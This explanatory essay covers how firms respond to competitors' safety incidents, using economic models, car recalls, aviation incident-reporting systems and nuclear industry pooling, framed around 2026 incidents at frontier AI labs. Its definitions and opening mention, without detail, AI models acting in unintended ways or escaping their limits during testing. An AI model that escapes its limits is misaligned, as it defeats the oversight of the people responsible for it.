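# How AI labs respond to a competitor's safety incident

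## What a firm gains or loses when a competitor fails

When a company's product injures people, leaks their data or acts in ways its maker did not intend, competitors can check their own products for the same fault and share what they find. They can also use the failure to win customers, staff and political favour. Airlines, chemical companies, drug makers and carmakers faced these choices long before AI companies did, and AI companies faced them again in the summer of 2026, after incidents during the testing of new models. Law, professional habit and money all influence what a company does. A rival's failure can make a company richer or poorer, and managers often cannot tell in advance which.

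A *frontier lab* is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. A *safety incident* is an event in which a product or system caused harm or unauthorised effects, or escaped its intended limits. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as two aircraft passing too close without colliding.

Outsiders can observe four reactions to a rival's incident. A *self-check* is a firm's review of its own systems for the fault the rival disclosed. *Distancing* is a public statement of how the firm's own product or incident differs from the rival's. *Disparagement* is public criticism of the rival's safety that presents the critic as the better choice. *Pooling* is sharing lessons from incidents with rivals, directly or through a *neutral third party*, a body that receives incident reports and neither competes with the reporters nor punishes them. Such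 a body may offer *de-identification*, which removes from a report anything that identifies the firm or person concerned. The law may also provide a *safe harbour*, a promise that, within stated limits, nobody will use the report to punish or sue the reporter.

One firm can show several of these reactions at once. In the same week, a lab may search its own systems for a fault, send the results to a third party and tell journalists that its product is safer than the rival's. Outsiders may find it hard to judge a firm's motives. After United Airlines had a passenger dragged off an overbooked flight in 2017, Southwest announced that it would stop overbooking. The decision changed a practice that travellers disliked, and it was also good advertising. Disparagement can also be accurate. A lab that points out a missing safeguard in a rival's product gives customers information they need, and makes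 money by doing so. The self-check is the hardest of the four reactions to observe, because a firm that finds nothing wrong, or finds something embarrassing, may never mention that it looked.

### Two effects and how to measure them

When a firm fails, its rivals can lose because customers, investors or regulators think less of the whole industry (the *contagion effect*), or gain because customers move to them (the *competitive effect*). Both terms come from *Contagion and Competitive Intraindustry Effects of Bankruptcy Announcements* (Lang and Stulz, 1992), which argues that a bankruptcy may reveal a weakness in one company that its rivals can exploit, or a weakness that the whole industry shares.

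Economists usually look for these effects with an event study. The researcher fixes the day on which the news broke, and uses a stretch of earlier trading days to estimate how a rival's share normally moves with the stock market:

expected return = α + β × market return

Here α is the share's usual drift and β is its sensitivity to the market. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one. Suppose a rival's share has an α of zero and a β of 1.2. If the market rises by 1% on the day of the news, the share's expected return is 1.2%. If the share falls by 0.8% instead, its abnormal return is −2%. The researcher adds up the abnormal returns over the days around the event and averages them over many rivals, so that unrelated news about any one company mostly cancels out.

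A positive average means that investors expected the competitive effect to outweigh contagion, and a negative one means the reverse. Because the method measures only the difference between the two effects, an average of zero can mean that neither occurred or that two large effects cancelled out. To separate them, researchers compare groups of rivals for which one effect should be stronger, such as sellers of close and distant substitutes, or firms in industries with few and many competitors.

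Lang and Stulz found that a bankruptcy announcement lowered the value of a portfolio of competitors by 1% on average. The loss was larger in heavily indebted industries, and in industries where the shares of the bankrupt firm and its competitors had tended to move together. In *Industry structure and ripple effects of bankruptcy announcements*, Cheng and McDonald compared two industries with very different market structures. Surviving airlines made abnormal gains when another airline went bankrupt, while surviving railroads made abnormal losses when another railroad did. Lenders also seem to take market structure into account. According to *Industry contagion in loan spreads*, companies pay more for loans in the two years around a rival's bankruptcy, and the increase is smaller in industries where a few firms hold most of the market.

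Frontier AI is an industry of few firms, so this evidence would favour the competitive effect there. But the comparison is loose, because a bankruptcy cripples or removes a competitor and a safety incident seldom does. *Effects of advertising and R&D on spillovers from a rival's bankruptcy* (2023) collects earlier estimates of how much the affected firm's own shares fall, which is more than 20% on average after a bankruptcy but about 1% or less after a product recall, a data breach or a case of deceptive advertising. When the firm's own shares fall so little, effects on rivals are harder to distinguish from ordinary daily movement. Researchers have nonetheless used event studies for air crashes and drug withdrawals. Event studies are harder to apply to AI because they need a share price, and frontier labs have mostly been private companies or parts of much larger ones whose shares respond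 to many things besides AI safety.

### An invented market of three labs

When a firm fails, the competitive effect is the earnings that rivals take from it. For example, if labs A, B and C earn 50, 30 and 20, and A loses 5 to the other two after a safety incident, split in proportion to their size, then B gains 3 and C gains 2.

Some customers also leave AI altogether or put off buying it. If this contagion costs every lab the same percentage of what it earned before the incident, B breaks even at 10%, where it loses 3 of its original 30, the same amount it gained. At 4% it loses 1.2 and comes out 1.8 ahead, while at 15% it loses 4.5 and ends up 1.5 behind.

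| Shrinkage of the market | Net change for A | Net change for B | Net change for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | −7 | +1.8 | +1.2 |
| 10% | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| 15% | −12.5 | −1.5 | −1 |

B and C break even at the same point because they divide A's lost customers in proportion to size. The break-even shrinkage equals the income that the failing lab loses to its rivals, divided by the rivals' combined income, here 5/50. (If the shrinkage applied to B's new income of 33 instead of its old 30, the figure would be slightly lower, about 9%.)

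If C fails instead of A and loses the same tenth of its income, its rivals gain only 2 on their combined income of 80. They are worse off if the market shrinks by more than 2.5%. The leaders therefore gain few new customers when a minor competitor fails, but if the public blames AI in general, they can lose as much as they would from the failure of a major one.

### When sharing a lesson pays

Suppose A has traced its incident to a cause that may also exist at B. If A explains the cause, B's chance of a similar incident falls by 2 percentage points. Such an incident at B would cost A 5, so explaining the cause is worth 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 to A. If A considers only its own finances, it shares the explanation when the legal and commercial cost of doing so is below 0.1. That cost includes lawyers' time, the risk that someone suing A obtains the explanation, and any technical secret the explanation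 reveals.

The loss of 5 in this calculation depends on strong contagion. If B had an incident and a tenth of its income, or 3, went to A and C in proportion to their size, A would gain about 2.1. For A to end up 5 worse off, the market would have to shrink by about 14%. If it shrank by only 4%, A would lose 2 but gain 2.1, leaving it slightly better off. A would then have no financial reason to warn B, even if the warning cost nothing.

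Most of the harm from a serious incident may fall on people who have no dealings with either lab. Suppose an incident at B does 100 worth of damage to the public and sharing a lesson costs A 0.2. The lesson saves the public 0.02 × 100 = 2 on average, ten times what sharing costs. But A gains only 0.1 from sharing, so it keeps the lesson to itself. Economists call such a benefit to people outside the decision an externality. B could in principle pay A for the lesson, but B would offer only what the lesson saves B, which does not include the public's losses.

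Labs that expect to deal with each other again have more reason to share lessons. Suppose that B also has lessons to offer, that each one lowers A's chance of an incident by 2 percentage points, and that a lab loses 10 if it has an incident, as A did in the middle row of the table. Receiving a lesson is then worth 0.2. Giving one still brings a gain of 0.1 and a loss of 0.2, for a net loss of 0.1. If the same numbers hold for both labs and both share, each gains 0.1. If only B shares, A gains 0.2 and B loses 0.1. If neither shares, neither gains anything. In a single exchange, each lab does better by withholding whatever the other does, so neither shares. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model in game theory of two parties who would both gain from cooperating but each do better individually by refusing.

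In a repeated exchange, B can respond to a refusal by never sharing again. A then chooses between gaining 0.2 once and gaining 0.1 now and in every later round. If p is the probability that the exchange continues for another round, steady sharing is worth 0.1/(1 − p) to A, which is at least 0.2 when p is one half or more. The threat works only if B can tell that A has withheld something, as it can when A leaves a public incident unexplained but not when A never mentions a near miss.

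The number of firms matters too. If ten labs earning 5 each replaced A, the incident at B would cost each of them 0.5 instead of 5, and the lesson would be worth only 0.01 to whichever lab held it. In a market with a few large labs, each bears a larger share of the damage to the industry's reputation, so it has more reason to prevent that damage, and it can more easily track who contributes. But each also gains a larger share of the customers who leave a failing rival. Concentration therefore makes pooling easier to sustain when contagion is strong, but makes silence more profitable when contagion is weak.

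### What customers infer from a rival's failure

Whether pooling helps a firm thus depends heavily on how far the damage spreads. *When Will a Brand Scandal Spillover and How Should Competitors Respond?* (Roehm and Tybout, 2006) reports three experiments on when a scandal at one brand lowers people's opinion of competing brands and the whole product category, and what a competitor should then do. *Rival Brands' Response Strategies to Mitigate the Negative Spillover Effects* (Arway, 2019), a master's thesis that set out to replicate the work, describes the experiments. In one, which had people rate food brands, the scandal damaged the category when the brand involved was a typical member of it. In another, participants judged Reebok less likely to be involved in a scandal like Nike's when the experimenters prompted them to think about how the two brands differed.

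For a scandal to change people's view of a rival, the rival has to come to mind when they hear about the scandal, and they have to treat the scandal as evidence about the rival. Psychologists call these conditions accessibility and diagnosticity. A denial gives people who already suspect the rival a reason to correct their view, but it leads people who had not thought of the rival to connect it with the scandal. Roehm and Tybout concluded that in the second case a denial "will boomerang".

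The 2009 peanut recall fits the advice to speak only once the damage has spread. Salmonella in products of the Peanut Corporation of America led to 714 reports of illness and nine deaths. Sales of jarred peanut butter fell even though it was not part of the recall. In Arway's account, Peter Pan issued press releases and advertisements to distinguish itself from the contaminated products and lost 45% of its sales, while Skippy kept quiet and lost 54%. The comparison is weak evidence because it covers only two brands with different histories, and Peter Pan had had its own contamination two years earlier.

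Experiments can establish cause, since the researcher decides who reads what, but participants judge familiar consumer brands from a short news story and spend no money. Their position is fairly similar to that of a casual chatbot user, but much less like that of a bank choosing an AI supplier. The bank's engineers can question the lab in detail and will probably ask about a rival's incident whether or not the lab has mentioned it. The boomerang result is also relevant to self-checks, because a lab that announces "we have looked for this fault and do not have it" is making a kind of denial. A lab that fears the same backlash may check for the fault and say nothing, so a lack of public self-checks is weak evidence that labs are not making them.

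Car recalls offer a test in actual markets. Borah and Tellis (2016), in *Halo (Spillover) Effects in Social Media*, studied 48 car models from four brands during a series of recalls. According to the University of Washington's *Social media amplifies damage of product recalls to firms, rivals too* (2015), the brands were Toyota, Honda, Nissan and Chrysler, and the researchers used software to classify the tone of daily posts on more than 1,000 car sites over 18 months. They analysed the posts with vector autoregression, a set of equations in which today's complaints about each car depend on earlier complaints about that car and the others. This method detects when complaints about a Toyota regularly come before complaints about a Honda that has no defect.

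A carmaker's recall can increase complaints about its rivals, a pattern Borah and Tellis call a "perverse halo". Complaints following a recall lowered a rival's market value by an average of $7.3 million over six days, which is very little for companies worth tens of billions. The effect on sales looks more serious. The American Marketing Association's *Brands May Suffer Impact from Rivals' Bad Press* (2017) reports that a 1% rise in concerns about a rival model was associated with a loss of $3.8 million in monthly sales revenue. The effect varied with the brand's nationality. A Toyota recall increased complaints about Honda and Nissan but reduced them for Chrysler, whose sales and market value rose for a time. Apology advertisements made things worse for both the recalled brand and its rivals because they drew more attention to the crisis.

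The method shows the order of events, but a common cause can produce the same order. A television report on faulty parts in Japanese cars might raise complaints about Toyota on Monday and about Honda on Tuesday without the first increase causing the second. The finding about nationality is probably the most useful for AI labs, since it suggests that people sort companies into groups before they assign blame. It is unclear how people would group AI labs. They might sort them by country, by whether a lab lets anyone download its models, or hardly at all. The finding on apologies is awkward for anyone who favours openness, because it gives rivals a reason to prefer that the failing firm say less. Borah advised against advertising an apology but recommended quickly publishing facts about the recall.

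The evidence conflicts on whether a crisis at a large company or a small one does more harm to competitors. Borah and Tellis found that a recall of the best-selling Toyota Corolla hurt the smaller Nissan Sentra more than a Sentra recall hurt the Corolla. Washington State University's *Food safety crises at smaller restaurant chains can hurt giants* describes an experiment with invented disease outbreaks at real restaurant chains. An outbreak at a leading chain such as McDonald's made people reluctant to visit a direct competitor such as Wendy's but had little effect on lesser-known chains, while an outbreak at a lesser-known chain put people off small and large competitors alike. The restaurant result suggests that large AI labs would have good reason to care about the safety of small ones, as the arithmetic for lab C also implies, while the car result suggests they would have less.

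### Two Volkswagen cases with opposite results

In September 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) measured how the scandal affected other German carmakers, such as BMW and Mercedes-Benz. It used difference-in-differences, which compared the change in their sales with the change over the same period in a group the scandal should not have affected. It also used demand estimation, which inferred from actual purchases how much buyers valued each feature of a car, including its badge. The other German carmakers' annual sales were 34.6% lower than they would have been without the scandal, and buyers valued their cars at $2,057 less on average.

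One year earlier, by contrast, competitors had gained from a Volkswagen recall in China. In October 2014 the company recalled 563,605 Sagitar saloons because a part of the rear axle could break. Fang, Astvansh and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Brands Change Their Advertising Spending*, followed 62 competing models in 308 regions for 31 weeks and found that their sales rose by 35.3% on average. The study compared the weeks just before the recall with the weeks just after it. It had no unaffected control group because every competing model was exposed to the recall at once. Other changes in the Chinese car market that October could therefore distort the figure, although the researchers obtained consistent results for another large recall.

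The two results are compatible. Bachmann and colleagues studied companies that shared a national reputation with a firm that had deliberately deceived people, while Fang and colleagues studied all cars in the same class as a model with a mechanical defect. The effect on rivals seems to depend on whether people believe that the cause of the failure exists elsewhere. A study of restaurants supports this reading. Chipotle, a chain of Mexican restaurants, had an E. coli outbreak in Seattle in 2015. *On the tip of the brain* reports that the reputation of other Mexican restaurants improved, but only if they were near a Chipotle and only while the outbreak was on people's minds. The study attributes the gain to the outbreak having come from practices that set Chipotle apart from other restaurants. Similar rivals were the most affected in both Seattle and the German case, but whether they gained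 or lost depended on the cause.

An AI incident could hurt or help the lab's competitors. Frontier labs build their models by broadly similar methods, so a failure that comes from training large models is likely to look like a problem all of them share, whereas careless handling of passwords looks like a problem at one lab. Cars are also a poor guide to the speed of the competitive effect, because a household buys a car every several years, while many users of an AI model can change supplier within a day. In a fast-growing market, contagion may appear only as slower growth, which is harder to notice than a fall in sales and easier for a lab to ignore.

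Fang and colleagues also recorded how the rivals responded, which few studies of this kind do. The competing brands halved their total spending on print advertising. They spent 25% more on advertisements about price and 71% less on advertisements about quality, and left general brand advertising unchanged. They tried to win Volkswagen's customers but avoided the subject of whose cars were better made. This helped them, because every 10,000 yuan a rival spent on advertising reduced its gain from the recall by 23.1%, and advertisements about quality accounted for the entire reduction. The brands that buyers were most likely to consider alongside the Sagitar cut their price advertising too.

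When Toyota recalled cars with sticking accelerator pedals in 2010, General Motors offered Toyota owners incentives to switch, and its marketing chief, Susan Docherty, said that "all of our vehicles are safe". Fang and colleagues note that some of the brands GM advertised most heavily in those weeks used the same accelerator pedal as Toyota.

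## Aviation from 1974: confidential reports and restraint about rivals' crashes

After a crash, competing airlines do not usually advertise their own safety records or offer discounts to the other airline's customers, as General Motors did to Toyota's. They also take part in the world's longest-running system for pooling reports of near misses, which the American government set up after a crash that a warning from another airline might have prevented.

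### The warning that did not reach TWA

On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514 was approaching Dulles International Airport, outside Washington, in cloud and strong wind. A controller cleared the Boeing 727 for its approach while it was 44 miles from the airport. The crew took this as permission to descend at once to 1,800 feet. That height was safe only much closer to the runway, and their chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for the stretch they were flying. On the way down, the captain noticed the higher figure, discussed it with his crew and decided the clearance overrode it. The aircraft hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

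The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, reported in its *Aircraft Accident Report* (1975) that pilots and controllers understood "cleared for the approach" differently. Pilots had grown used to controllers keeping them clear of high ground, while the controller expected the crew to do this themselves. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and also runs air traffic control, had known about the confusion for several years.

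Another airline's crew had made the same early descent in October 1974 and landed safely. The NTSB did not name the airline, but NASA's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996) identifies it as United. In January of that year, United had begun letting crews report mistakes anonymously and without punishment, and this crew did so. After contacting FAA staff in the Dulles tower, United believed that controllers would in future give this clearance about 30 miles out and watch the flights on radar when they had time. It also showed the chart to several pilots, who all read it correctly. United therefore saw no need to recommend anything to the FAA, but it warned all its crews that an approach clearance would "generally put the flightcrew on their own".

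Retellings of this episode differ on whether the FAA knew. NASA's 1996 history records that United notified the agency, while NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes the incident as "shared within company only". According to the accident report, the tower heard about the incident but nobody warned other airlines, which explains the difference. There is no sign that United kept quiet to gain an advantage over TWA. It treated the event as one crew's misreading, a natural conclusion from a single near miss. A similar report from a second airline would have pointed to the chart or the wording of the clearance, but nobody was collecting such reports. The FAA had no formal system for reporting unsafe flight procedures near airports, and witnesses told the NTSB that people kept hazards to themselves because they feared punishment.

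### How a report travels through the ASRS

The FAA announced a reporting programme in May 1975, six months before the NTSB finished its investigation. It soon concluded that people would report more if someone else received the reports. A pilot who described her own mistake to the FAA would be confessing to the agency that could suspend her licence. NASA researched aviation but had no power to punish anyone, so in August 1975 the FAA agreed that NASA would run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) as a neutral third party. The system began operating in April 1976. The FAA pays for it and provides the safe harbour.

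A pilot who misreads a chart and flies too low for a minute can report it on a paper or online form, with her name and contact details on a separate strip at the top. Anyone else can file a report too, including controllers, cabin crew, mechanics, dispatchers and drone operators, and airlines can forward reports from their own systems.

NASA's staff send reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, with the reporter's name attached in both cases. Two analysts with experience as pilots, controllers or mechanics screen each report within five working days. They group reports of the same event, choose which to analyse fully, and sometimes phone the reporter with questions. NASA then date-stamps the strip, returns it to the pilot and keeps no copy. It deletes anything else that might identify her or anyone she mentions, adds the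 analysed reports to a public database and destroys the originals.

The pilot needs the stamped strip if the FAA learns of her mistake from someone else, such as a controller. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency will not ask NASA for her report or use it against her, but it may still investigate with other evidence and record a violation. It will then waive the fine or suspension if she broke the rule by accident and can prove that she reported the event within ten days of when she learned of it or should have. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or conduct that shows she is unfit to fly, and she loses it if the FAA has found her in violation of the rules in the previous five years. The policy covers only the FAA's own penalties and does not mention lawsuits or discipline by an employer.

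When a report describes a hazard that others could encounter, the analysts send a de-identified alert to whoever can remove it. Urgent matters go out as Alert Bulletins and lesser ones as For Your Information notices, and NASA discusses some of them in a monthly call with the FAA. NASA cannot order anyone to act, but in 2023 a notice about confusing taxiway markings led Los Angeles airport to promise a larger, better-placed painted cross. NASA also publishes extracts from reports in a monthly newsletter, so pilots at every airline can now learn a lesson like United's.

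NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) counts more than 2.3 million reports and 8,150 alerts in total. In February 2026, the system received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts. The FAA's 2021 guidance states that NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality, and that record probably explains much of the volume of reports. Railways, hospitals and fire services have built similar systems, and the 2026 SAFE proposal would create one for AI.

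However, the reports are a poor measure of how often something happens. Reporting is voluntary, and the waiver gives people more reason to report events the FAA might punish them for than hazards that break no rule.

### Airline programmes, flight data and the shared database

Later programmes added information that the ASRS discards or never receives. After trials at USAir, American and Alaska Airlines, the FAA let airlines set up Aviation Safety Action Programs (ASAPs), in which employees report to their own company without fear of FAA penalties. Representatives of the airline, the union and the FAA review the reports together. The airline can then retrain a crew or rewrite a procedure, which is hard to do from an anonymous account. Many airlines also run flight-data monitoring, known in America as Flight Operational Quality Assurance. Software searches recordings of routine flights for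 signs of danger, such as an unusually steep descent, and finds events that the crew did not notice or report.

In 1997 the FAA and the industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which identifies the main causes of fatal accidents and agrees on remedies that airlines adopt voluntarily. Since 2007 CAST has been able to use Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), a database that combines the airlines' employee reports and flight data with government records. Airline safety staff also meet twice a year at a closed conference called InfoShare.

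The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) gives an example of what the combined data can reveal. Airliners carry equipment that warns the crew when the plane is too close to the ground, but pilots reported that it sometimes went off when there was no danger, and they were starting to take it less seriously. ASIAS analysts worked out what set off the false warnings, CAST recommended two changes, and reports of false warnings fell. A single airline would have had fewer cases to study and been less able to tell an equipment fault from a habit of its own pilots.

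Airlines contribute data to ASIAS on condition that nobody uses it to compare them. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, an industry-supported safety body, investigators who want to publish findings from the pooled data need the agreement of ASIAS's board, which looks for uses that show how the whole system operates rather than how one airline or crew performed. The secrecy extends to the regulator's own staff. The Washington Times (2013) reported that H. Clayton Foushee, the head of the FAA's audit office, defended it as necessary to get airlines to hand over information. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2021), the transport department's auditor, found that ASIAS held data from 41 airlines, which the FAA said accounted for 99% of American airline operations. It also found that FAA inspectors still could not see national trends that would have helped them oversee airlines, and that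 the FAA had no robust way to prioritize requests for analysis.

CAST's best-known figure is an 83% fall in the fatality risk of American commercial aviation between 1998 and 2008. The FAA attributes this to CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities", and nobody has measured how much each contributed. No comparable group of airlines operated outside the arrangement, and fatal crashes are so rare that a few can change the trend. ASIAS can account for very little of the fall because it started only in October 2007. By 2018 CAST had adopted more than 100 safety measures, and the most recent 22 were based on ASIAS data.

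After the TWA crash, the FAA also ordered airlines to fit ground-proximity warning systems. FAA's *Boeing 727-231* credits these systems and their successors with helping to cut the rate at which airworthy aircraft flew into the ground from one in 3 million flights to less than one in 20 million. Pooling probably helped to reduce deaths, since CAST could use it to find problems and check whether remedies worked, but the 83% figure reflects the combined effect of everything that changed in those ten years.

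### What a crash does to other airlines

Airlines might find restraint easy if a rival's crash brought them little business. In *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) found that an airline lost roughly 1% of its share value on average after a serious accident, far less than the accident cost society. Until 1978, while the government controlled American fares and routes, passengers hardly reacted to accidents. After deregulation, there was only weak evidence that they avoided the airline that had crashed.

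*The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes* (Bosch, Eckard and Singal, 1998) compared rivals by how much their routes overlapped with those of the airline that crashed, to separate the competitive effect from contagion. Frightened passengers can switch only to an airline that flies where they want to go, and share prices did better for rivals with a large overlap than for those with a small one.

Airlines that compete on the same routes are therefore best placed to profit from a rival's crash, and would have the strongest commercial reason to draw attention to it. They seldom do, which suggests that something besides the small size of the average gain holds them back. One reason may be that any airline can have a crash. An airline that exploits a rival's accident invites the same treatment later, much like a lab that stops sharing in the repeated exchange described earlier. Advertising about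 safety also reminds passengers that flying can be dangerous.

### Whether airlines learn from each other's accidents

Pooling reports is useful only if firms change what they do. In *Learning from Complexity*, Haunschild and Sullivan (2002) studied accidents and incidents at American airlines from 1983 to 1997, treating a later fall in an airline's rate as evidence of learning. Generalist airlines, which had a broad range of operations, improved with the experience of others, while specialists learned mainly from their own mishaps. Specialists learned more when those mishaps had varied causes. Varied causes seem to make a company look beyond simple explanations such as pilot error, the explanation at which United's inquiry stopped in 1974.

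In *Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*, Baum and Dahlin (2007) found that large American freight railroads learned mostly from their own operations when their accident rates were close to the level they aimed for. When their rates were much better or worse than that, they learned more from other railroads. A company whose safety record is about what it expects may therefore pay the least attention to a competitor's failure. The study covers only railroads, from 1975 to 2001, so it supports a claim about airlines only by analogy.

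Airlines learn less reliably from near misses than from accidents. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) used a statistical model to compare each American airline with itself over time from 1990 to 2007. Airlines had fewer accidents following their own accidents and those of other airlines. They also improved after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after events with no clear warning of serious harm.

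All three studies infer learning from later safety records, which can improve for other reasons. If ground-proximity warnings reduced crashes, the reduction would appear in a statistical model as learning from TWA, even though the airlines were obeying an order. The studies are stronger evidence that accidents at one firm lead to improvements at others than that firms voluntarily seek out the lessons.

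### Airbus, Boeing and the claim that nobody competes on safety

People in aviation often say that airlines do not compete on safety. This is largely true of safety departments, whose staff exchange details of their own mistakes with rival airlines at InfoShare, but it is less true of marketing. Around the turn of the century, Airbus promoted its four-engined A340 against Boeing's twin-engined 777 for flights over oceans, and Virgin Atlantic painted the slogan "4 engines 4 longhaul" on its A340s. Passengers could understand the point without either company mentioning engine failure. The industry tolerated the campaign, perhaps because it attacked a type of aircraft and did not exploit a particular accident. Both companies later moved to twin-engined aircraft for the same routes.

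Airbus had a much larger opportunity in March 2019, when regulators around the world grounded Boeing's 737 MAX after two crashes that killed 346 people. Airbus sold the MAX's only close competitor, the A320neo family, but its executives did not publicly present their aircraft as the safe alternative. They still pursued Boeing's customers. When the owner of British Airways announced in June that it intended to buy 200 of the grounded aircraft, Airbus's sales chief, Christian Scherer, said that his company would like a chance to compete for the order.

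In January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died, but the accident led to months of scrutiny of Boeing's factories. That March, Airbus's chief executive, Guillaume Faury, told a conference in Berlin that he was "not happy" about his competitor's problems and called them bad for the whole industry.

Professional norms may explain this restraint, but so may Airbus's commercial position. Airbus had sold its production of single-aisle aircraft years ahead, so it could not have quickly supplied many customers who turned away from Boeing. Many of its own customers also flew the 737 and would not have wanted Airbus to frighten their passengers. Spirit AeroSystems, which built the 737's fuselage, made parts for Airbus too, so Airbus risked the kind of embarrassment General Motors faced over the shared accelerator pedal. Airbus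 was also gaining without saying anything, delivering 863 aircraft in 2019 while Boeing delivered 380. An AI lab that can add customers within a day, and whose customers have little stake in the rival's product, would have fewer of these reasons to stay silent.

### The 2025 collision near Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter collided with an American Airlines regional jet that was about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The helicopter was following a published route along the Potomac River that passed beneath the approach to one runway. At the route's maximum height of 200 feet, a helicopter over the eastern shoreline would pass about 75 feet below a landing airliner. Controllers relied on helicopter pilots to see the airliners and keep clear of them.

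Several sets of data had contained signs of the danger, which NTSB chairwoman Homendy (2026) described to Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*.

| Source of data | What it recorded near the airport | Use before the collision |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' reports (ASAP) | 85 reports of close calls with helicopters, February 2020 to October 2024 | The jet's operator reviewed its own pilots' reports |
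| Cockpit instructions to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft | About 15 a month, April 2023 to March 2025 | ASIAS had access to data from ground receivers but did not actively monitor them |
| The FAA's automated risk detector | About 390 encounters a month within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically, October 2021 to December 2024 | FAA staff reviewed flagged events one at a time |
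| FAA radar records | 348 encounters within 500 feet on two helicopter routes, January 2018 to February 2025 | The FAA did not use them to track close encounters |

The detector's monthly average implies about 15,200 encounters over the period, close to the 15,214 that Gizmodo reported. Many of these would have been ordinary traffic in crowded airspace, so the total overstates the number of narrow escapes. The 348 encounters within 500 feet are harder to explain as ordinary traffic.

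The FAA's air traffic division could see nearly all of this information. Between June 2022 and May 2025, the detector produced 874 preliminary reports for the area, and the division's reviewers classified none of them as a near collision. They mostly checked whether somebody had broken a rule, and a helicopter pilot who had an airliner in sight could legally pass very close to it. The FAA also had no standard definition of "too close" for comparing airports or years. Each safe passage seemed to confirm that the method worked, and Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley found that airlines do not learn from near misses of this kind.

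Some controllers saw the pattern, and after a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a group of them proposed moving or closing that section of the route. They repeated the suggestion in later years, and members recalled getting no explanation of why their superiors had not adopted it. The group also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because it used "hotspot" for places on the ground. FAA rules required a review of the route every year, but the agency could not produce a record of any. In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB cited the placement of the route, the failure to review routes and data, and the failure to act on recommendations.

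The organisations flying the aircraft knew less. PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, took part in ASIAS but could not see the detector's output or the radar records. The Army did not belong to ASIAS and did not monitor flight data from its helicopters, so it did not know that they routinely flew above the permitted height. Its pilots had filed no reports of near collisions in the Washington area. The helicopters often lacked the kind of collision-avoidance equipment that airliners carry, so an airliner's crew might receive an urgent instruction to climb while the helicopter pilot who had caused it never found out.

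The reporting systems had collected the warnings, but no one had the job of combining them, telling everyone involved and moving the route. Fear of punishment, which had kept people quiet before 1974, explains only part of this failure. Some FAA staff told investigators that they feared retaliation for raising safety concerns, but controllers had filed 520 confidential reports about the airport between 2011 and 2023 and said they felt comfortable doing so. Commercial rivalry had no visible role, since the bodies that failed to exchange information were an airline, an army and a regulator.

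The NTSB asked the FAA to create a public database of close encounters and to notify everyone involved in each one while the data are still available. There is some evidence that notification works, since one helicopter operator in the area changed its procedures after learning that its aircraft had been setting off collision warnings in airliners.

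## Nuclear power and chemicals from 1979: industry clubs with and without sanctions

Nuclear power also had a near miss whose lesson did not reach the people who needed it. On 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost the water supply that carried heat away from its reactor. Pressure rose in the cooling system, and a relief valve opened to let steam escape but then stuck open. The valve stuck because its control circuit was missing a relay, according to a list of accident precursors on the website of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors.

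Cooling water drained through the valve, but the operators' gauge showed the level rising because steam forming elsewhere in the system pushed water towards the gauge. The operators concluded that they had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. After about twenty minutes they realised what had happened and closed a second valve behind the first. The reactor had been running at only 9% of full power and suffered no serious damage.

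On 28 March 1979 almost the same sequence began at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators there also cut back the emergency water, but their reactor was near full power, and more than two hours passed before anyone closed the second valve. About half the core melted. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse in 1977, later defended the crew in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*.

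Babcock & Wilcox, which made the reactor at Three Mile Island, could have warned the plant's operators. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at plants it supplied before the accident, and it had not told its customers. Thirteen months before the accident, one of its senior engineers wrote that operators needed more precise instructions, but his warning got lost inside the company. United Airlines had known of only one early descent at Dulles, while Babcock & Wilcox had evidence of a pattern that no single plant could see. Most of the plants' owners were regional monopolies, so rivalry between them does not explain why this information wasn't shared.

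### How the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations works

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island hurt companies that had nothing to do with it. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) cites a fall in the shares of electric utilities generally, an example of the contagion effect, and notes that regulators had approved no new American nuclear plant since the accident. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. Its founding chairman said that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee", and Joseph Rees took the title of his history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), from that remark.

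Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to INPO and sends it details of operating problems and equipment failures. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With INPO* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, describes how INPO's analysts screen events for significance and tell the whole industry about any that could happen at other plants.

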